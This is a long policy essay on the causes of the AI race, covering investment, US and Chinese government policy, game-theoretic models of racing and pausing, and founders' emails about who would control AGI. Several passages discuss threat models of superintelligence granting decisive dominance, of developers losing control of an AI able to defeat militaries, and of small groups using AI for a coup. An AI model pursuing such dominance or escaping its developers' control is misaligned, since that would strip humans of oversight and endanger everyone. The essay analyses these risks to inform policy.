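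Share prices also react to ordinary business news. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, not the $70 billion investors had heard a few weeks before. Oracle's shares fell 6 per cent that day, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 8 per cent. Cape Fear Advisors caution that this shows only that one event followed the other. But the difference between the two figures came largely from whether sales through cloud partners were counted, and an investor paying for a chance at permanent dominance would hardly have cared about that. At the end of October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day, partly because of planned capital spending. If most investors had thought the biggest spender would win everything, they should have welcomed that spending.

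### Spending that profit explains poorly

Some investors have paid for much vaguer prospects than these. In 2019, Altman admitted that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and said it would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. Investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion in April 2025, though it had no product and no plan to sell one before it had built superintelligence. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence from Google, although Google was paying DeepMind's bills.

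None of this proves a singleton ambition. Biotechnology investors also wait years for revenue, and founders may value independence or scientific discovery for its own sake. But sales forecasts can't have been the main reason for these decisions, so beliefs about what superintelligence would do for whoever had it may also have influenced them.

OpenAI's present commitments are harder to classify. Its $730 billion of computing contracts equals nearly 15 years of revenue at the current rate. Anthropic's contracts equal about ten years of its revenue, but that revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, so a few more years of rapid growth would make them affordable. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, barely changed in October and November, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its leaders may be spending more than any sales forecast would justify because they expect a larger prize, or they may be too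 optimistic about sales. OpenAI may also be able to cancel some of the contracts, but it has not disclosed cancellation terms for most of them.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much roughly every 12 hours. Even if hopes of a decisive prize explained all of that first investment, it would equal only a tiny fraction of this year's spending. But without that investment, ChatGPT might have arrived later, and so might the spending that followed.

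## How much national security explains, and where it becomes a bid for dominance

Governments barely appear in company accounts, but they decide which chips can cross borders and which rules AI developers must follow. Officials in Washington also talk about "dominance", which could mean either selling more computing power than China or ruling the world. If they mean ruling the world, some of the pressure they add to the race comes from a singleton ambition. Otherwise, it belongs with the ordinary commercial and military incentives.

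### States that want safety and states that want more

In a 2011 summary of his theory for the university magazine GW Research, the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguished security-seeking states, which want only to protect what they have, from greedy states, which want to change the existing order. A government is rarely certain which kind it faces, but it usually has some idea. Americans worry more about Iran acquiring nuclear weapons than about Britain's existing arsenal because they are confident that Britain wants only security.

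In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser explained that he chose the word "greedy" because terms such as "expansionist" blur two reasons for expanding. A state may want more for its own sake, or it may think it needs more to be safe.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how two security-seeking states can each decide that the other is greedy. A government knows its own weapons are for defence and assumes its rival knows this too, so when the rival objects, the government concludes that the rival is an aggressor. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. An American official who is sure his country would use superintelligence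 responsibly could misread Chinese alarm in the same way.

Glaser thinks a rational government should not assume the worst just because a rival is arming, since a frightened state would arm too. Suspicion can still grow if each side thinks the other may already feel safe, because a state that feels safe and arms anyway is more likely to be greedy. Such suspicion is sometimes correct. Jervis points out that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, with disastrous results.

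How strongly a state reacts depends on what it would lose by holding back while its rival did not. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got one first. The programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Similarly, governments can safely wait to see what their rivals do about superintelligence if they could survive coming second, but not if the first to build it will gain a decisive lead.

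Motive alone doesn't settle what belongs with the ordinary incentives. A purely defensive government might decide that it will be safe only when no rival can threaten it, which is a singleton ambition held for the sake of safety. A greedy government might want a disputed island and never think of ending all rivalry. It is more useful to ask what would satisfy a government:

- If it would settle for parity, or for a lead that left its rivals able to defend themselves, its motive is ordinary, even if it behaves aggressively.
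- If it wants a lead large enough to disarm them, it has a singleton ambition.
- If it would settle for parity but races because it thinks a rival wants such a lead, it is acting on fear of a rival's singleton.

### What Washington says and does

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, that is close to a singleton ambition. The plan's introduction, as quoted by Asia Times, gives the more modest reason that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won without disarming the Soviet Union.

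Two White House advisers described the goal as something like a sales target. Sriram Krishnan said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), and he wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. David Sacks said it would count as winning if American technology made up, say, 80 per cent of the world's computing power in five years, MeriTalk reported. That target would leave a fifth of the world's computing power to others, which a government that wanted to end all rivalry would probably not accept.

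Sacks was criticising a rule that restricted exports of AI chips. He didn't want advanced chips to reach adversaries, but he argued that technology companies win by spreading their products. A government that measures success by market share has a reason to loosen its chip controls on China, as Washington has repeatedly done.

Executive orders are better evidence than speeches because they change what people can do. Fortune (2026) describes a December 2025 order that weakened state AI laws on the grounds that global dominance required companies to be free of "cumbersome regulation". The following month, Sacks said he worried that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race. He warned of defeat again in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported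 that he was again arguing for a hands-off approach.

In each case, the race was an argument for lighter regulation, which AI companies would want anyway. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release, promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance" and quoted a compliment to Trump from the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. The pressure is still real, because lighter regulation lets companies release models faster and with less testing, whatever officials believe about how the race will end.

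Government budgets would be the best evidence, but companies pay for most American AI development. The Action Plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and none is a government project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the idea of such a project was gaining influence but had not yet much affected military or industrial policy. Officials may believe a decisive lead is possible and think private companies will reach it sooner than a government laboratory. But they would then be entrusting control of the world to firms that answer to shareholders, and it would be odd not to supervise those firms much more closely.

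The White House's 2026 plan to vet the most advanced models before release would add some supervision. Vetting takes time, which a government in a decisive race would be reluctant to lose, but it would also give officials an early look at anything with military uses. The plan is therefore consistent with either a national security motive or a bid for dominance.

### What China seems to want

Most of the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence points to other goals. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Xi Jinping has publicly presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and that the Chinese state promotes companies that make cheaper chips and powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those policies suit a government that wants influence and exports, and perhaps independence from American suppliers.

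Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that the American Enterprise Institute cited his announcement as a reason for the United States not to pause alone. But the plans were Alibaba's, and the investment is about a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. Kimi K3's results show that Chinese developers can match American ones on some tasks, but they aren't evidence of the state's aims.

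The open-weight models are evidence against a bid for a decisive lead, because rivals can study them and build on them. Releasing them could still be a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, since free models reduce the leader's income. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), mentions evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI widely than in developing the most advanced models. CSIS also reports that Washington and Beijing were negotiating privately about holding formal talks on AI. These negotiations are only weak evidence against a bid for a decisive lead, because a state that wanted one might talk to gain time.

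China could have a secret superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think such a project would need data centres too large to hide from satellites. But it is hard to tell from satellite images what a data centre is being used for, and China is building many of them for ordinary reasons. On the public evidence, Beijing appears to want security, income and influence, and its investments in those goals would also let it try for superintelligence later.

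### The argument for a decisive lead

The best-known arguments for a decisive lead came from people who had worked in AI labs. Aschenbrenner expected those who had superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, no state can accept coming second, and a state that can't rely on its rivals to hold back has to come first. A state that wants only security could reason this way. Glaser noted in 1997 that even a state with no greed would see value in expanding if it faced a greedy rival and expansion would make it safer.

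Dario Amodei proposed a version for a group of countries, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until its remaining adversaries preferred accepting the same offer to competing. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991".

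Amodei wanted to protect democracy, and several governments would share the power. His coalition might never have a single agency at the top, so it might not strictly be a singleton. But he wanted a lead large enough to make rivals stop competing, which goes well beyond ordinary security. Even a Chinese government that wanted only to survive could fear this plan, because the Soviet Union, a communist superpower, ceased to exist in 1991. Katzke and Futerman think such proposals give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

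Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that states know it. They argue that racing for it would still be self-defeating, because a state would have to get past three dangers in turn.

The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. A superintelligence project could avoid provoking such an attack in only three ways. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at that scale. Or the rival might think it could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to be careful. Tight security could stop the rival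 from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every other military could defeat its owner's too. It would also have to improve very quickly to give a decisive lead, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it. If they succeeded, the few people in control of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. They could stage a coup, and the United States might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

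One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on the belief that it would give a decisive lead. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. They choose to build because they would consider a Chinese superintelligence a disaster whether or not China kept control of it, since they would be at the mercy of either China or the superintelligence.

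Suppose the same leaders no longer believed superintelligence would be decisive. A Chinese system would be a comparable disaster only if China lost control of it. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, holding back would carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster (20 per cent × 10 per cent), and building would be five times as dangerous. The leaders might still want the ordinary benefits of building, but fear of disaster would be a reason to wait.

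Because of the three dangers, Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then

holding back = 10q

racing = 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is better if q is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

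This low threshold depends on the assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing together (0 compared with 1). If being left behind were worth −7, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. A rival's decisive advantage would make being left behind that bad. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the prospect of such an advantage also makes racing together nearly as bad, because the race would probably lead to war or loss of control. Someone who thinks those dangers are modest should demand much stricter inspection.

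They also treat each state as a single rational actor. This assumption matters most for the danger of a coup, because a small group that expected to control the winning system might see a coup as a reward.

### Whether an early lead would last

Katzke and Futerman think only a sudden jump in capability could be decisive. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, found that a gradual lead could also become permanent. The study models a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. It assumes that AI can do any work a human can, and that its owners can control it.

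Each gap can close as the follower learns and invests. But the gaps can also feed each other. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, better AI attracts wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would close if left alone, the leader still pulls away when

β × ρ > a × b

where β is how strongly wider use improves quality, ρ is how strongly better quality widens use, and a and b are the rates at which the two gaps close. If both rates are 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so β and ρ need to be only slightly above 0.2. No self-improving AI is necessary.

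Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the leader's and follower's economies moved back towards parity. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A head start of two years instead of three months hardly changed how often the two economies diverged, but it made extreme gaps more common.

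These shares aren't forecasts, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters. One parameter controls whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows by itself, and its values were drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. So 62.5 per cent of the draws would be expected to assume self-reinforcing progress from the start. Such progress was present in 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The simulations show that a lasting lead is possible under many assumptions and that extreme leads mostly require AI that speeds up its own improvement, but they can't show how likely either is.

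Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. A medium-strength effort to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6 per cent of cases with it. A government that expected self-improving AI would therefore have reason to act against a leader before it could be sure the lead was dangerous.

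The study makes the White House's interest in market share harder to classify, because wide use helps a lead last. An official who wanted the largest AI ecosystem might be trying to sell more chips or to put China permanently behind. But a 100-fold difference in income is not the same as world domination, since a much poorer state that kept a working nuclear arsenal could still deter an attack. The study also distinguishes the capacity for dominance from the intention to use it.

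### When states would choose to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues model two states choosing whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or at a faster one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss of c from accidents, misuse or war.

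If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a state that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they can both keep to the normal pace, provided that each trusts the other to do so.

Suppose A is 100, x is 0.25 and c is 15. If second place is worth 60, as in an ordinary rivalry, a government gains 10 by accelerating, which is less than c. If both governments come to believe that the winner will take nearly everything, and second place is worth only 10, the gain rises to 22.5, which is more than c. The change in belief is enough to make restraint unstable, even though the technology is no less dangerous and neither government has become greedier.

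Ordinary incentives can do the same when AGI is some way off. In a second version of the model, states choose a fixed pace and collect economic returns each round until AGI arrives. If p is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable only if the extra return from accelerating is less than

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (c − (0.5 − x)(A − B))

With p at 0.9 and second place worth 60, the limit is about 0.56 per round. A state that could earn 0.6 more each round by accelerating would do so even if it weren't seeking a decisive lead. If second place were worth only 10, restraint would have to earn at least 0.83 more than accelerating. As p approaches 1, ordinary returns alone determine whether a state accelerates.

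AI already brings in large returns, so this version of the model seems closer to the present race. It allows for some cooperation. If each state can detect that its rival has accelerated and threaten to accelerate permanently in response, both may hold back for the sake of future returns. This works best if mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration, which is doubtful while customers are waiting for better AI. The model also assumes that exactly one state will reach AGI and that both states agree about the costs and benefits.

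### How the size of the prize affects a pause

The May 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two self-interested states to keep a moratorium on superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing one.

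Take two equally capable states and suppose that the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the paper's formula gives it about an 82 per cent chance of winning in a fairly predictable contest. The racing state then expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives a C of about 1.59. If a catastrophe is worse than that, neither state gains by breaking the pause. If W is 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3, so a state gains less by racing and the threshold falls to 0.81.

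| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.95 |

Between the two thresholds, both states may pause or both may race, depending on whether they trust each other. A less decisive prize therefore makes an agreement possible at a much lower level of fear, but the states almost always still need to trust each other. When one state is well ahead, the paper finds that the leader may also pause while the follower races to catch up.

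Uncertainty about the technology also helps. If the contest is twice as unpredictable, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chances of winning, so the first threshold for W = 1 falls from 1.59 to about 0.76.

A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so the model compares careful development with careless development. It can't show whether states would agree that nobody should build superintelligence at all.

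The paper also argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes. Those are signs of concern, but American policy moved the other way in 2025 with Trump's Action Plan, which Fortune describes as dismantling many of the rules on AI research. A government can grow more worried about catastrophe and still loosen its rules if it worries even more about losing the AI race.

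### What would remain without the belief in a decisive lead

If every government became convinced that no country could gain a decisive advantage from AI, Washington would still want American companies to supply most of the world's computing power and would still have reasons to override state laws that slowed them down. China would still support its chipmakers and model developers. Both countries' militaries would still want better intelligence, cyberweapons and drones. Nearly everything the two governments are publicly known to do for their AI industries fits these aims, so most of the government pressure to spend more and move faster would probably remain.

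The dispute over Taiwan would also remain, and Glaser considered it the most dangerous issue between the two countries. He was fairly optimistic about the rest of the relationship because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make both countries hard to attack. A decisive AI would remove that protection. If neither government thought such an AI was possible, each could tolerate being somewhat behind.

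The biggest change would be in how much risk governments accept. Officials who tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because they can't bear to fall behind would no longer have a good reason to. Governments would also have less reason to sabotage a rival's data centres, and a small breach of an agreement would matter less. In the May 2026 model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.4 makes a pause stable for almost any positive level of harm from a catastrophe.

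This estimate is based on governments' public actions. Some officials may already privately believe that the first superintelligence will determine who rules the world, and secret military programmes could reflect that belief. The belief could also spread if one country's AI visibly began to speed up its own improvement. A government that had been concerned with market share might then start to fear for its survival, and its budgets and orders could change quickly.

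## What AI founders and leaders wanted and feared, 2010 to 2026

Officials' private beliefs about superintelligence are mostly secret. The founders of AI labs are easier to study because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of their emails public. In the earliest emails, from 2015, the founders were already worrying about who would control AGI, although OpenAI had nothing to sell.

### What counts as evidence of a motive

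Private messages written before people know how events will turn out are usually better evidence of motive than what they tell the public. OpenAI's early talk of openness is an example. In December 2015 Altman drafted an announcement that promised to spread AI technology as widely as possible. Less than four weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told the others that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. It was "totally OK to not share the science", he wrote, although sharing it would help with recruitment for now. Musk replied, "Yup." Both messages are in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on LessWrong whose compiler checked every email against the original.

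Each side in a lawsuit publishes what helps it, and OpenAI (2024) released its own selection of emails while Musk was suing, with added commentary and some passages blacked out. A LessWrong commenter noticed that OpenAI's version of one important 2017 email differs by a few words from the court exhibit, though not in the passages about control of AGI.

No court has released a similar set of emails from DeepMind. The fullest account of its early years is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) book event, Mallaby said he had spent more than 30 hours with Hassabis and spoken to about a hundred other people, but not to Altman. His account of why OpenAI began may therefore lean towards DeepMind's view.

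### DeepMind's hope for a single project

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to Mallaby's book, he shared the assumption that a "singleton" scenario offered the best chance of safe AI. He pictured a group of elite scientists working on superintelligence in a secluded research centre. He was picturing a single development project, whereas Bostrom's singleton is a world order. But if the first superintelligence gave a decisive lead, whoever ran the project would have had to decide what to do with it.

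The plan was partly a way to avoid a race, since a project without rivals can spend as much time on safety as it needs. It could work only if everyone able to start a rival project trusted Hassabis enough to join his project or stay out of the field.

The investor Peter Thiel bought half of DeepMind for $2 million when, as Mallaby told CFR, the first AI product was clearly more than a decade away, so sales forecasts can't explain why anyone invested. When investors asked about a product, Hassabis replied that he was working on the biggest invention in human history. The investment could still make sense to someone with no views about superintelligence, because a start-up doesn't need customers if a large company will buy it, and Google paid $658 million for DeepMind in early 2014.

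Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. He had met Hassabis through Thiel and told him that a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI as well. Hassabis rejected Musk's bid because he had no serious computing power. Mallaby told the audience that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, but in his book Mallaby mentions the nobler aim of safeguarding DeepMind for humanity. Either aim would have led Musk to bid, so we can't tell from the bid which one motivated him.

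### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI (*OpenAI email archives*). If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. He didn't mention customers or an enemy state.

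Altman was writing to Musk, who was very rich and had lost DeepMind to Google the year before, and he may have picked the argument most likely to persuade him. Mallaby describes Altman as a "silver-tongued friend" who suggested the idea to Musk. The email is therefore better evidence of what Altman thought Musk feared than of what Altman feared himself.

Musk's messages leave little doubt that he feared a DeepMind victory. In February 2016, in an exchange about salaries with fellow OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. This message is weaker evidence because he was answering a question from the New York Times.

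His fear affected spending as well as entry into the field. He told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. OpenAI quickly raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

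Even so, some of the researchers gave up a lot of money. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's founding team also received Y Combinator stock, worth about $260,000 each at Brockman's own conversion rate. Including salary, the package was roughly $535,000, less than half of Facebook's offer. Zaremba wasn't maximising his salary, but that doesn't prove he feared Google, because he may have wanted better colleagues or more interesting work.

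The founders' alternative to one mind ruling the world gave a lot of power to very few people. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Where the right use wasn't obvious, "the 5 of us would decide". He wrote that the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Musk agreed to all of it. This falls short of a singleton ambition if the founders shared the power, but someone at DeepMind who read the email could reasonably have doubted that they would.

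By July 2017 OpenAI's plans looked much like those of an organisation that wanted to dominate. In an email OpenAI published, Sutskever urged his colleagues to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to one start-up's chips. With enough money, he thought, they could influence the conditions in which AGI would be created. But a lab would need the same chips even if it only wanted to stop a rival's singleton.

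Musk also gave a more personal reason for backing OpenAI. He told Tucker Carlson in an interview that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. The New York Times described an argument in which Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life forms. Musk's fear here was that the winner of the AI race might not care whether humans survived, so a well-meaning monopolist would have relieved it.

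LessWrong commenters disagree about how much Musk's argument with Page mattered. One thinks OpenAI would not have launched without Musk, and that he might never have backed it if he and Page had understood each other better. Another thinks people like Musk want to do the most important thing themselves, so he would have found some other fault with his competitors. If the second commenter is right, Musk would have gone into AI even if he had not feared Google.

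### The 2017 letter about an "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and agreed with Musk to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive. In an email about the board, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly and his influence to settle at about 25 per cent. OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, also claims that he said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

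On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They warned that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered to him a great deal. They shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they argued that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

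In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk that the terms he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. Their email is the best single piece of evidence that fear of someone's singleton influenced what a lab did, because objecting put OpenAI's funding at risk. They wrote that they had not objected earlier for fear of losing their partners. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Anyone who cared only about money or about beating Google had good reason to accept his terms.

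They had nearly done so. They confessed that they hadn't pressed him about control because they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. So the same two people held both motives, and money influenced them more until the last day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they also questioned Altman's wish to be chief executive and asked about his political goals.

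OpenAI's founders set out to prevent one man from controlling AGI, and less than two years later they suspected one of their own of wanting to control it. People who start a lab for this reason have to decide who controls the lab, and those who dislike the decision can leave and start another.

Musk resigned in February 2018, just after warning that without drastic action everyone except Google would end up irrelevant. He said he would pursue AI at Tesla instead. Brockman wrote in an email that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and that he wanted OpenAI to have a "better red than dead" outlook. This reverses the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recalled, and is a sign of low enmity. In the same email, Brockman wanted OpenAI to grow from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. Low enmity might make a lab more careful, but it evidently doesn't stop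 one from trying to grow quickly.

### The labs that followed

The motives behind the later labs are less well documented. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. In July 2026 Musk said they had left because they no longer trusted Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk is not a neutral source, since he had sued Altman and his own company rents computing clusters to Anthropic. If he is right, distrust of Altman led to the lab's founding, but the founders could have distrusted him without expecting him to rule the world.

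In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Musk started xAI and signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He may have wanted the pause because he was behind, or decided to compete because he expected nobody to pause. In August 2026 he was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his reason incomprehensible.

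Sutskever wrote about the danger of an AGI dictatorship in 2017, and in 2023 he took part in the board's brief removal of Altman. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which refuses to sell anything until it has built superintelligence. That refusal suggests he wanted to escape commercial pressure, but it doesn't show whose singleton he feared, if anyone's.

| Lab | Started | Evidence of a motive about control | Commercial prospects at the time |
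|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Moderate: a biographer's account of Hassabis's hopes for one project | First product more than ten years away |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Strong: private emails about Google and DeepMind | No product, and a non-profit structure |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Weak: a rival's later account of distrust | OpenAI had begun to sell access to a language model |
| xAI | 2023 | Mixed: old fears and an old quarrel | ChatGPT had shown that people would pay |
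| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Indirect: a founder's letter from 2017 | Very good, but the company put off selling |

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 did not settle who had wanted what. Musk sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others over OpenAI's change from a non-profit lab to a large commercial company. In May a federal jury in Oakland found that he had brought his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The News International reported in July that he intended to appeal.

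### How fear of one lab created others

DeepMind wanted to be the one safe project. Musk feared what its leaders would do if they succeeded, so he helped start a competitor, OpenAI. People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders then left and started more competitors, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are now the two leading labs.

National security played little part at the beginning. In July 2017, a year and a half after OpenAI was founded, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a sequence of steps for OpenAI that ended in "Government project (when: ??)". Customers and military interest were both largely absent in 2015, so that year is the closest AI has come to a natural experiment on the fear of a rival's singleton. The fear led to a new competitor, OpenAI. In the contest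 model, an extra entrant raises total effort most when there are few others, which suggests that the timing mattered.

In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, but that OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's later split from it had sped up the race. People rarely volunteer that their own project backfired, which makes the remark more credible. But it also presents Musk as the person who started the race, and it criticises a company he was still fighting in court. In the same interview, he called for regular safety meetings between the leading companies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

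The new labs also hurried one another. Mallaby's book describes OpenAI rushing to release ChatGPT after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies. If both are right, Anthropic's founding hastened the release of ChatGPT, which turned AI into a commercial race, although by then OpenAI may only have been afraid of losing attention to a competitor.

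DeepMind's behaviour is evidence against a large early effect. Mallaby told CFR that DeepMind was "super chill" about OpenAI in 2015 and 2016, apart from some regret over losing Sutskever to it, and that it stayed fairly relaxed until ChatGPT. Then Hassabis told him, "This is war." So although OpenAI was founded out of fear, it barely troubled DeepMind, the leader, for about seven years, until consumers took to ChatGPT.

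### Whether commerce would have done the same

After ChatGPT, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese developers and other companies had ample commercial reason to enter or expand, even if they did not fear DeepMind. Commerce might have started the race even without OpenAI. Google already had language models in 2022, and other investors were interested long before that. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he was talking to had some interest in donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. With that much money available, somebody would probably have founded an ambitious AI lab within a few years.

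The fear therefore probably affected when the race started more than whether it started. Timing can still matter a great deal while spending is growing so fast. The largest cloud companies' annual capital spending has nearly tripled in two years. If the boom had begun two years later and followed the same path, they would now be spending about a third as much. With a one-year delay, they would be spending a little under 60 per cent as much. Nobody knows how long the delay would have been, and a later boom might have grown faster because it would have started with better chips. The gap would also shrink once spending levelled off.

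Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. His book contains the argument that rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies. One reviewer isn't persuaded, because more hostile countries have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation and because, by the book's own account, Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The emails support the reviewer on how the race started, since Altman proposed a rival to Google two years before Musk wrote about Chinese competition. Mallaby's view is more convincing for the period after ChatGPT's release, when any company could see how much money was at stake.

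The belief that AI was inevitable was one of the causes of the race. Altman began his first email to Musk with the judgement that nobody could stop AI, and based his case for a new lab on it. Other people could have used the same reasoning to justify their own labs. A LessWrong commenter argues instead that even someone who is sure AI will come shouldn't hasten it.

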